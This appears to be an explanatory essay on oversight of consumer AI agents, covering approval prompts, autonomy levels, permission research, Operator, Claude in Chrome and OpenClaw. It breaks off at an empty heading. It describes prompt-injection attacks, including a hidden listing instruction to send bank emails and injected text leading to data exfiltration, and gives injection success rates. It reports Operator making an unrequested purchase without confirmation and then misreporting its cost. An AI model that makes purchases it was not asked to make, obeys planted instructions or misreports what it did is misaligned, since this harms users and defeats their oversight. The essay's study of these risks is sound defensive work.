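# Personal AI agents for non-experts: confirmation, default permissions and oversight

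## What a personal agent is, and what earlier software taught about asking permission

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on one person's behalf in their accounts and on their devices, often in the background. While a chatbot can explain how to book a room, a personal agent opens the booking site, fills in the form and pays. *The keys to your accounts*, a Hindustan Times explainer from September 2026, adds that an agent can start work on a schedule or when some event triggers it, and that it keeps a long-running memory of what its user likes. People give it their email logins and card details so that it can do these things.

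Someone or something then has to decide which of the agent's actions go ahead. The first consumer agents, in 2025, mostly left that decision to the user and asked before important steps. The agents launched for the general public in late 2026 work in the background and ask less often. Designers of email assistants, phone apps and web browsers had faced similar choices for years, and researchers had studied how people responded when software asked for permission.

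### One request, four kinds of action

Suppose a user types "organise my weekend trip" and goes off to cook dinner. The agent reads her mail to find the dates she and a friend agreed on, searches for places to stay, messages a host to ask about a late arrival, and then pays the deposit.

These steps carry very different risks. A consequential action is one that spends money, discloses information, binds the user or is hard to reverse. Paying is consequential, and so is sending the message, which tells a stranger when the user will be away from home and may commit her to dates. A bad search does her almost no harm. Reading mail is harder to classify because it changes nothing by itself but exposes private material to a system that will soon write to strangers.

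An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it, for example paying this host €240. A standing permission is given once and covers later actions without a new request, such as permission to spend up to €300 on lodging. Default permissions are what an agent may do when the user has changed no settings. If the product ships with messaging switched on, the agent writes to the host without asking, even if the user has never opened the settings page and so never decided to allow it. The scope of a request is the set of actions it authorises. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "organise" in her request includes paying, so the agent has to pick a reading.

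Strangers can also interfere through prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a host's listing could contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI assistants to attach the guest's recent bank emails to any enquiry. The model behind the agent receives both the user's request and the listing as text, and it may follow instructions in both.

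An approval prompt may not catch this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks whether it may send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name is ordinary. The prompt shows only the next step, so it doesn't reveal that the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier. A request to send "trip details" to the host could hide the bank emails in the same way.

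Designers therefore have tools besides the permission prompt. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, for example by running it in a separate virtual machine or controlling its network access. An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that allows, blocks or refers an agent's action in place of the user. Any reviewer, human or automated, has a miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through.

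### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's remaining role. Their running example is a research report, but the table applies the levels to the trip.

| Level | User's role | The weekend trip at this level |
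|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and books. The agent suggests searches and summarises listings when she calls on it. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent draft a plan together and split the work. She can take over any of the agent's tasks midway. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks what she prefers on price or location. She steers it by message and may be unable to take over directly. |
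| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the room itself. It contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants her to sign off a consequential action such as the payment. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays. She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

On this view, developers choose the level, and a very capable agent can operate at level 2 if they make it consult the user. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. For the trip, a company can therefore make the agent ask more often, or it can withhold the payment card so that the agent cannot pay even if it rarely asks.

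Other scales use confusingly similar terms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, includes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI, rather than the user, is the consultant, and higher autonomy comes with progress in general capability. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the user-role version, traces the idea of graded automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. The user-role version fits personal agents best because it describes what the user has to do.

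Approval prompts are the characteristic control of level 4, and Feng and colleagues were uneasy about them. They asked how to keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping requests and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. They also raised the possibility that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's might gradually persuade the user to approve risky steps. They added that a level 4 agent that needs only a single easy approval to act is nearly as risky as a level 5 agent, which needs none. Their essay is conceptual and includes no user experiments, so evidence on whether people do rubber-stamp has to come from other work.

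### Why non-experts are the hard case

A non-expert here is a user who cannot judge an agent's technical steps or foresee what a permission allows, even if she is clever and careful. In Feng and colleagues' level 4 example, the agent stops to ask for an API key, a credential that lets one program use another's service. Unlike a programmer, most people planning a weekend away have no idea what handing over a key entails. They can see only that refusing might hold up the job.

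Defaults also matter more for these users, since changing a setting requires knowing what it does. The best evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Firefox and Chrome users who had opted in to statistics reporting responded to security warnings. When Firefox could not verify a website's identity, it showed a warning, and anyone who wanted to continue had to confirm an exception. By default, Firefox stored the exception permanently, which made it a standing permission. About a fifth of the users who continued turned this default off.

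Akhawe and Felt took that fifth as a sign that some people were thinking while they clicked. The other four fifths matter more when choosing default permissions. Some of them presumably wanted to keep the default, so the figure doesn't directly measure inattention. But the option was in a dialog they had to click through, whereas an agent's settings are usually in a menu that nobody has to open, so it would be surprising if more than a fifth of non-experts opened it.

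### Control or delegation: the debate of 1997

The argument over whether software should act for people at all predates these products. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records their debates on the question at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which the user points at things on a screen, sees the effect at once and can reverse it. His main reason was that people take responsibility for what they do with a system when they understand the display and can predict what the system will do. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents suggested that the computer was responsible, when the cause of a failure was always a programmer or an operator.

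Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software that uses knowledge of its user's habits, acts without being asked and keeps running while the user does other things. She argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that people had more and more tasks to keep track of, and that the new users were consumers who could not program their video recorders. She thought people delegate once their workload reaches a certain point. For example, she left car repairs to her mechanic without knowing or wanting to know how they were done.

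In hindsight, Kasbah, a system from her group, looks like a small personal agent with a well-made standing permission. A user could tell it to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. Setting those limits took no technical knowledge, and the worst outcome was selling the CD for $9.

Shneiderman drew a counterexample from the debate itself. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most of the pictures were blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself for giving no instructions, Wexelblat for pressing the button, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design without proper feedback. When an agent books the wrong room, the blame could likewise lie with the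 person instructing it, the agent's own action, or the manufacturer's design.

Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the title suggests. Maes held that agents complement good interfaces and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman would accept hidden adaptive machinery as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. They still differed when someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that she had kept to applications where errors would do little harm, because she thought it very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will disengage it in an emergency, even when it could have helped.

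Maes's case for agents clearly covers searching for a place to stay, but not paying a host. A user who says "Organise my weekend trip" is asking for both, and neither position establishes where the agent should stop.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, described a way for software to decide case by case whether to ask the user before acting. Its example was LookOut, an addition to the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It could then do nothing, ask her, or fill in an appointment, and it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible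 results weighted by their probabilities.

A worked case shows what this implies for a payment. The numbers are illustrative and are not Horvitz's. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants the action. A right action is worth +1 and a wrong one −20, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking costs 0.2 for the interruption. Suppose also that the user is attentive: she says yes when she wants the action and no when she does not. Then:

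- doing nothing yields 0;
- acting yields *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−20) = 21*p* − 20;
- asking yields *p* × 1 − 0.2 = *p* − 0.2, because the attentive user stops every wrong action.

The agent should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.99. Below 0.2, doing nothing is better than asking. Above 0.99, acting is better than asking, because 21*p* − 20 is then greater than *p* − 0.2.

| Chance *p* that the user wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
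|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −17.90 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −9.50 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.05 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.58 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.895 | Act |

At 95 per cent confidence, acting without asking is slightly worse than doing nothing. The upper threshold, above which the agent should act without asking, is 1 minus the inconvenience of asking divided by the harm of a wrong action. If a mistaken message to the host does harm of 2, the threshold falls to 0.9. If a pointless search does harm of only 0.1, asking is never the best option, and the agent should search whenever *p* is above about 0.09. Under the same rule, the agent can therefore act without asking at one step of the trip and ask first at another, roughly as a sensible human assistant would.

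Horvitz let the threshold for acting vary with the situation. An unwanted action annoys a person more when she is deep in other work, so the threshold should rise then. He also found that users wanted more time with longer emails before LookOut stepped in, so he made it wait longer on those. Users could set the two thresholds themselves. Another of his principles was that software should do less when unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week. An agent unsure about the trip could likewise draft the message without sending it, or hold a room without paying.

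The rule suits personal agents less well than one would expect from the arithmetic. LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since a wrong guess only opened an unwanted calendar window and the user still checked the appointment before saving it. Also, *p* is the system's own estimate, based on the text it reads, and in a prompt injection an attacker has written some of that text. An agent that mistakes a planted instruction for its user's wish will also be confident that the user wants it done, and the rule lets it act when its confidence is high.

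The result depends even more on the assumption that the user is attentive. If she says yes to everything, an agent that asks first makes the same right and wrong payments as one that acts without asking, and each request adds a loss of 0.2.

### What people did with the prompts

Android phones offered a large natural test of that assumption. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the screen that Android then showed before installing an app. The screen listed which of 134 possible permissions the app would get. Users saw the list only at that point, and could either accept all of it or cancel the installation.

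The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and separately watched 25 people in a coffee shop install apps on their own phones. They did not reveal that they studied security. After each participant had passed the permissions page while installing a coupon app, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people counted, four had looked at the page, ten had not looked but knew that such a list existed, and ten were unaware of it, including two who took the page for legal terms. In the survey, 17.5 per cent reported looking at permissions the last time they installed something. The coffee-shop sample is tiny, and the true share behind its 17 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 37 per cent, but two quite different methods produced nearly the same figure.

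Understanding was worse. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and 8 out of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. About half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32 per cent of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as gave the right answer. Even the researchers learned late that any app could view and edit the photo library without needing a permission, and they had to revise their answer key.

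In the same study, people who had owned an Android phone for longer scored no better, so using the system did not teach them what the permissions meant. Attention helped, but even those who said they looked at permissions answered only 30 per cent of the questions correctly, against 19 per cent for the rest. The calculation above therefore assumes both that the user reads the prompt and that she understands it.

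Some people did use the screen well. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that such a minority might protect everyone else through user reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read while choosing an app. Reviews only work when many people face the same app with the same permissions, so they can't help someone judge a prompt about a single message to one host.

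So few people may have looked at the list because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval prompts as their number grows. About 90 per cent of apps showed a warning, and one participant had stopped worrying about location because so many apps asked for it. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped, but three remarks made in a coffee shop are weak evidence of approval fatigue.

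*Trained to accept* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) provides firmer evidence of habit. Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog, varied along three dimensions, to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users consented less often when the request was polite or the button wording made clear that the choice was voluntary, contrary to what social psychology would predict. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell used response times, and whether people opened the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They concluded that years of unavoidable licence screens had trained people to click "accept". Users are likely to bring habits formed on other companies' dialogs to an agent's approval prompts, especially if those prompts look like cookie banners.

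Browser warnings did considerably better. Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in May and June 2013. Users continued past 9 to 23 per cent of warnings about malicious software or phishing (sites that impersonate others to steal passwords), depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the warning was that a site's identity had failed a check, users continued 33 per cent of the time in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

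These rates look better than those from earlier laboratory studies, perhaps partly because of the laboratory setting itself. In a 2007 experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53 per cent of 57 participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did so. In a later experiment, more than 40 per cent of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue. People take more care with their own money, and data from real use on this scale are a better guide than laboratory results.

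The gap between the two browsers may have more than one cause. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome one, which suggests that a little friction helps. But Firefox also remembered exceptions, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit, so Chrome's users saw more warnings that they had already judged harmless. Akhawe and Felt found separately that users' attention fell as warnings became more frequent.

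How often a warning is right probably matters too. The phishing and malware warnings were almost never false alarms, but the identity warnings often were, because a badly configured server triggers them just as an attacker does. A user who clicked through might have been right to do so. An agent's prompts are likely to resemble the identity warnings. If the agent mostly does what its user wants, "yes" will be the right answer nearly every time, and the user will learn to give it.

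People who ran pre-release versions of the browsers, whom Akhawe and Felt took to be more technical, ignored warnings more often than other users, though they may have had better reasons to. In an older interview study, by contrast, novices said they would click through a warning on a bank's website, and advanced users said they would not. This discrepancy is a reason to trust records of behaviour over what people report about themselves.

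The way a choice is presented also affects what people choose. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More of them accepted tracking when the cookie notice offered a plain yes or no than when they had to allow each use of cookies separately. If an agent offers only "allow" and "refuse" buttons, some of the approvals it collects will likewise result from that format.

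### Asking at the moment of use

The Android permission screen that Felt and colleagues studied appeared too early, before the user had opened the app or knew why it needed her contacts. She could refuse only by giving up the app. With Android 6.0, released in 2015, Google moved requests for sensitive permissions to the moment when a running app needs them. The iPhone already handled location requests this way.

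The change fixed two faults. Requests now came at a moment that made their reason clear, as when a map app asks for the phone's location just after the user has asked for directions. Refusing also became easier, because the user could deny an app access to the camera and still use the app. The earlier study offers weak evidence that context helps people understand permissions. When laboratory participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, 24 per cent showed competent, if imperfect, comprehension, while 3 per cent passed the abstract quiz, though the two tests differ too much for a strict comparison.

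However, asking for permission in context does little to offset the effect of repeated requests. Approval given at the moment of use also became a standing permission, so someone who let a weather app read her location on Monday had also let it do so on Thursday, when she was thinking about something else.

Roesner and colleagues, whose work Felt and colleagues cite, went further with user-driven access control. It replaces the separate permission question with something the user does anyway, so pressing a camera button also gives permission to take a picture. This depends on the user pressing the button, but on the weekend trip the agent presses the buttons. It needs access while she is in the kitchen, and a prompt that arrives then lacks most of the context that made these requests work on phones.

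### Watching a system that is usually right

When there are few enough prompts, the user's job changes from answering questions to monitoring. This tends to lead to what research on aviation and other automated work calls automation complacency, the failure to monitor an automatic system closely enough because it usually works. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of experiments on it. In a typical experiment, a participant steers a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system watches the engine gauges and occasionally misses a fault. People catch nearly all of the missed faults when they only have to watch the gauges, but far fewer when they also have to steer, particularly if the automation has been consistently reliable until then.

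Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this to people shifting their attention away from whatever seems to work without supervision, which is usually reasonable. They found the effect in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions also failed to prevent the related problem of automation bias, in which people rely on a system's advice instead of checking for themselves. Hossain and colleagues conclude from this literature that an agent's approval screen should link each claim to the recorded events behind it, because a summary that users cannot check can lead them to rely on it too much.

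Oversight is meaningful when the person overseeing has the information, attention and power to stop a wrong action. An activity log and an off-switch provide the information and the power, but not the attention. Participants in the gauge experiments had the information and the power and were explicitly told to watch, yet they still missed faults once they had something else to do. The user who asked for a weekend trip hasn't been told to watch, and she delegated the job so that she could cook.

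## 2025: consumer agents that ask before they act

The first personal agents for consumers involved their users much more in the work. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator to American subscribers of its $200-a-month Pro plan. Operator ran in a remote web browser rather than the user's own. It took screenshots to see each page, then clicked and typed as a person would. In July OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read from connected apps such as Gmail. Subscribers to the $20-a-month plan could use ChatGPT agent too.

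OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes four ways to keep the user in control. Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, hand over the browser for logins and payment details, require the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites, and decline some tasks.

Booking the weekend trip with Operator would have gone roughly like this. Operator needs the user's email, so it asks her to take over the browser and log in, and it takes no screenshots while she types her password. Because email counts as sensitive, Operator reads it in "watch mode", which pauses the task if she becomes inactive or leaves the page. Once it has the dates, she can do something else while it searches for rooms. It should check with her before it messages the host, and again before it completes the booking. If the booking site has no card on file, she takes over again to enter one. If the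 host had asked for a bank transfer, Operator should have refused to make it.

OpenAI chose controls for Operator based on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator had to ask before buying anything, since a wrong purchase, such as the wrong shoes, would be annoying. OpenAI did not allow it to trade shares at all because that seemed too risky.

Each control has a gap. Watch mode can confirm that the user is present but not that she is paying attention. When she takes over the browser to log in, the model doesn't see her password, but the browser stays logged in afterwards, with access to whatever the account contains. Refusals protect even a user who understands nothing about the task, but they make the agent less useful. On a standard set of chat requests, Operator avoided needless refusals 55 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o,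 its underlying chat model.

### How often Operator asked

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, gives error rates from before and after OpenAI added these controls. The rates are for a model that OpenAI replaced within months.

OpenAI first gave the unprotected model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have undone within a few minutes. The other five were potentially severe or at least partly irreversible. In those five, the model emailed the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, ordered the wrong food, and twice removed the labels from a batch of emails. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these worse errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

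OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalise needless requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent. It also doesn't cover how users respond to the requests.

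OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduce risk by about 90 per cent. That is so close to the 92 per cent that the estimate seems to depend on users spotting the mistake when asked. With the medication reminder, she would have had to notice a wrong date in an otherwise correct entry. The coffee-shop study of Android permissions gives little reason to expect most people to notice such an error.

Operator also had defences against prompt injection. OpenAI tested the model on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The model was susceptible in 62 per cent of them without protection and in 23 per cent after training. A separate monitoring model watched the screen and could pause the task. It raised false alarms on only 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, so it rarely interrupted people. It caught all but one of 77 attacks that OpenAI's testers had devised, though these are probably a poor guide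 to what criminals would try later.

### The $31 eggs

Two weeks after the launch, Operator bought groceries for a columnist without being asked. Geoffrey Fowler wrote in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he had asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He had given it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, without considering that his accounts held saved credit cards.

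Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which required a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to the basket to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added delivery, priority and service charges, a bag fee and a tip, for a total of $31.43. It reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.

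Fowler had asked for a search, so the purchase was outside his request. Even if he had asked Operator to buy eggs, OpenAI's rules required it to get his approval before paying. The handover for payment details didn't prevent the purchase because his card was already in his account. Watch mode didn't stop the agent when he left, presumably because a grocery site didn't count as sensitive enough.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Operator could skip a confirmation because the model itself decided when to ask. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published part of OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, from a copy obtained by Johann Rehberger. They tell the model to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before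 intermediate steps such as putting items in a cart. To follow them, the model has to recognise which click is the final one. A payment system that blocked every charge until the user approved it would not depend on the model's judgement.

A model that mistakes the order button for a way of checking the total will press it without asking, so one misunderstanding can cause both a serious error and a failure to ask. The system card's figures look more reassuring if these failures are treated as independent. On that assumption, if 5 per cent of tasks contained a serious error and the model failed to ask 8 per cent of the time, only 0.4 per cent of tasks, or one in 250, would contain a serious error that the user had no chance to stop. A similar misunderstanding may have led Operator to buy the eggs, though Fowler could reconstruct only part of what it did. The AI Incident Database, a public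 collection of such cases, lists his article as its only report of the purchase.

### ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model. In an addendum to that model's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version of Operator asked for confirmation 94 per cent of the time in the same test, and before every financial transaction in the test set. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, which followed in July, OpenAI compared the agent with both versions of Operator and gave slightly different figures for them.

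| Test | Operator, January model | Operator, May model | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that called for it | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Disregarded irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
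| Resisted attempts to make it fetch private data and pass it on | 58% | 75% | 67% |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the 91.0 per cent an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many of the failures. ChatGPT agent did much better on the most serious actions, asking before every financial transaction, every change to document permissions and 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. An unapproved payment for the weekend trip would therefore have been much less likely than an unapproved change to her calendar.

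The new agent had more tools and many more users than Operator, but the rest of the table shows that it was worse than the May version at refusing bank transfers and protecting private data from attackers. The last three rows cover the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it. OpenAI evidently didn't trust the model by itself, since it switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch and kept watch mode for email and banking sites.

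According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent required the user's input for tasks such as checking out a shopping cart, but when it asked only for feedback, it could in some cases continue without a reply. It might therefore ask which neighbourhood a user prefers, then carry on without an answer if they are busy.

### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an agent that ran as an extension in the user's Chrome browser, where she was already logged in. This spared her the repeated logins that Operator required, but it also gave attackers more targets.

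Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers. Users decided which websites Claude could access, in effect giving it standing permission for each one. Claude was supposed to ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial services. An experimental "autonomous mode" dropped most of these requests for approval but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

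Anthropic tested 123 cases of prompt injection, covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time before it added new safeguards and 11.2 per cent afterwards. In one attack that succeeded before the new safeguards, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking. Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without complete protection could be a good idea.

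The 11.2 per cent figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and most web pages contain no attack. Anthropic also ran every test in autonomous mode, so an attentive user with the default settings would have had another chance to refuse. Willison still had a point, because attackers can send the same message to thousands of people at almost no cost, and at that rate they would succeed with about one in nine of the agents that read it. The figure can't be used to rank Anthropic's agent against Operator, because the two companies used different attacks and counted different safeguards.

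By 2026 these numbers were out of date. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against its newer models, even without the extra safeguards, and that the company had therefore retired the test. Part of the improvement may come from changes in method, since Anthropic also adopted a grader with fewer false positives and let the models reason before acting.

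Its replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional testers. Without added safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and 3.8 per cent of the time against the newer Opus 5. With the current safeguards, they never succeeded against Opus 5. The highest success rate against any of the newest models was 0.3 per cent, and Anthropic judged all of those cases low in severity.

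That is a large improvement, although the company measured it on its own product. The best safeguards of November 2025 reduced the success rate of the newer attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. A low rate shows that an agent resists the attacks its makers know about, but people keep inventing others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a personal agent.

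With the general release, Anthropic also began using a classifier to approve actions by default. The classifier checks each action against the user's request and allows it if it seems safe. Users can instead choose in the settings to approve actions themselves.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that developers should stop well short of full autonomy. They considered the values people cite when promoting agents, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and examined how the benefits and risks for each change as the user gives up control.

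Their reasoning starts from the language models inside agents, which make mistakes and behave inconsistently. A person can ignore a bad answer from such a model, but when the model carries out a series of actions, an early mistake affects everything after it. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Actions that are safe one at a time can also be harmful together. On the weekend trip, the agent might read in the user's mail that her friend is recovering from an operation, then ask the host for a ground-floor room and explain why, which would tell a stranger about the friend's health.

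An agent becomes fully autonomous when it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Until then, the developer decides which functions the agent has and can, for instance, block messages to third parties. A fully autonomous trip agent might find the booking site's message form too slow and write a program to email forty hosts directly, bypassing any limit the developer had built into the form. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They concluded that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

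Their prohibition is narrower than the title suggests. Under their definition, an agent that reads mail, messages hosts and pays deposits without ever asking is still semi-autonomous if it uses only the tools its developer gave it. Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy by the user's role, would place the same agent at their highest level. The prohibition therefore doesn't settle whether a personal agent should ask before paying. Their broader claim, that risk rises as the user gives up control, is relevant, but they support it with reasoning and examples and don't measure how fast the risk rises.

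They also cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident shows that human checks can matter enormously, but those people had independent instruments and a strong reason to look carefully. A user answering an approval prompt on her phone usually has only the agent's own account of what it is about to do.

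### The cost of watching

An agent that must be watched may save its user little time, and early reviews of Operator offer some evidence of this. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reports that getting bananas, seltzer and raspberries into an online cart took 15 minutes. Finding the price of a ride to the airport took five minutes, compared with about ten seconds on the reviewer's phone. A list of walking tours in London took only a minute, and the reviewer could have done something else meanwhile. Much of the delay came from logins and from Operator's mistakes about where he lived, so these times reflect an immature product more than the effect of confirmations, though somebody had to be present to correct the mistakes.

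Many people also don't want to watch an agent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company tried an agent that works in a browser. Eight said they wanted to do other things while it ran, largely because it was slow. The participants were already familiar with such agents, and non-experts are probably no keener to supervise one.

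The trip shows that the kind of supervision matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that booking it by hand takes 30 minutes and instructing the agent takes two.

| What the user does | Her time, including instructions | Time saved, before any repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent for 30 minutes | 32 minutes | None; she loses 2 minutes |
| Answers two approval prompts, at a minute each | 4 minutes | 26 minutes |
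| Nothing after giving the instructions | 2 minutes | 28 minutes |

The reply is decisive against constant watching but much weaker against a few well-placed prompts. Removing both prompts saves her only two more minutes per trip. If a wrong booking takes two hours to sort out, the prompts save time overall as long as they prevent more than one wrong booking in 60 trips. OpenAI found that the unprotected Operator made serious errors at a rate of five per 100 tasks. At that rate, the prompts would save as much time as they take if she caught one error in three.

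Prompts save less time as agents improve. If only one trip in 100 went wrong, two prompts would take more time than they saved, even for a user who caught every mistake. She might still want them, because a lost deposit or a message to the wrong person does harm beyond the time spent on repairs. The table also leaves out waiting time. If the agent asks for approval just after she has left her phone in another room, it may sit idle for an hour while someone else books the place.

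Mitchell and colleagues don't demand constant watching, and they acknowledge that tracing and fixing an agent's errors can be slow and stressful. It is still disputed whether less demanding supervision would catch the errors that matter. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* is optimistic because people already delegate work to other people and have developed many ways of monitoring them. But its argument is about organisations, which can pay someone to do the monitoring. The user planning a weekend away has to rely on herself and whatever the company built into the product.

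OpenAI was already planning for less supervision when it launched ChatGPT agent. Users could schedule a completed task to repeat weekly and get a phone notification when the agent finished. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised that users were "always in control" and that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required of them.

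## OpenClaw: an agent with few confirmations spreads beyond programmers

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built an agent that could work with hardly any approval steps while OpenAI and Anthropic were adding them to theirs. He told an interviewer that he "was annoyed that it didn't exist". He had a prototype within an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). Willison (2026) searched the project's records for its old names. The records start in late November 2025, with a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. By January it was a personal assistant called Clawdbot. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, so the project became Moltbot for a few days and then OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

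### How it works

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that connects an existing AI model, such as Claude or GPT, to the owner's computer and accounts. The owner installs it on her own machine and messages it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. Many owners bought a Mac mini for it and left it running day and night.

Suppose the user planning a weekend away sends her request to OpenClaw. A program on her computer, called the gateway, passes it to the model along with the recent conversation and a list of tools. These tools can run commands, read and change files, control a browser and send messages. The model replies with a call to one of them, such as a command that searches her mail. The gateway runs the command and returns the result, the model picks the next step, and this repeats until the job is finished.

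OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the same machine, so it can recall next month that she prefers the ground floor. It can also run jobs on a schedule, which continue after the conversation that created them has ended, so it could check room prices every morning without another request. Add-ons called skills let it do new tasks. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) compares them to apps, except that the agent decides when to use a skill and how to combine it with others.

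Unlike Operator, OpenClaw can work on a computer that already holds the owner's files and passwords, and it can reach any account she connects.

### Why people wanted it

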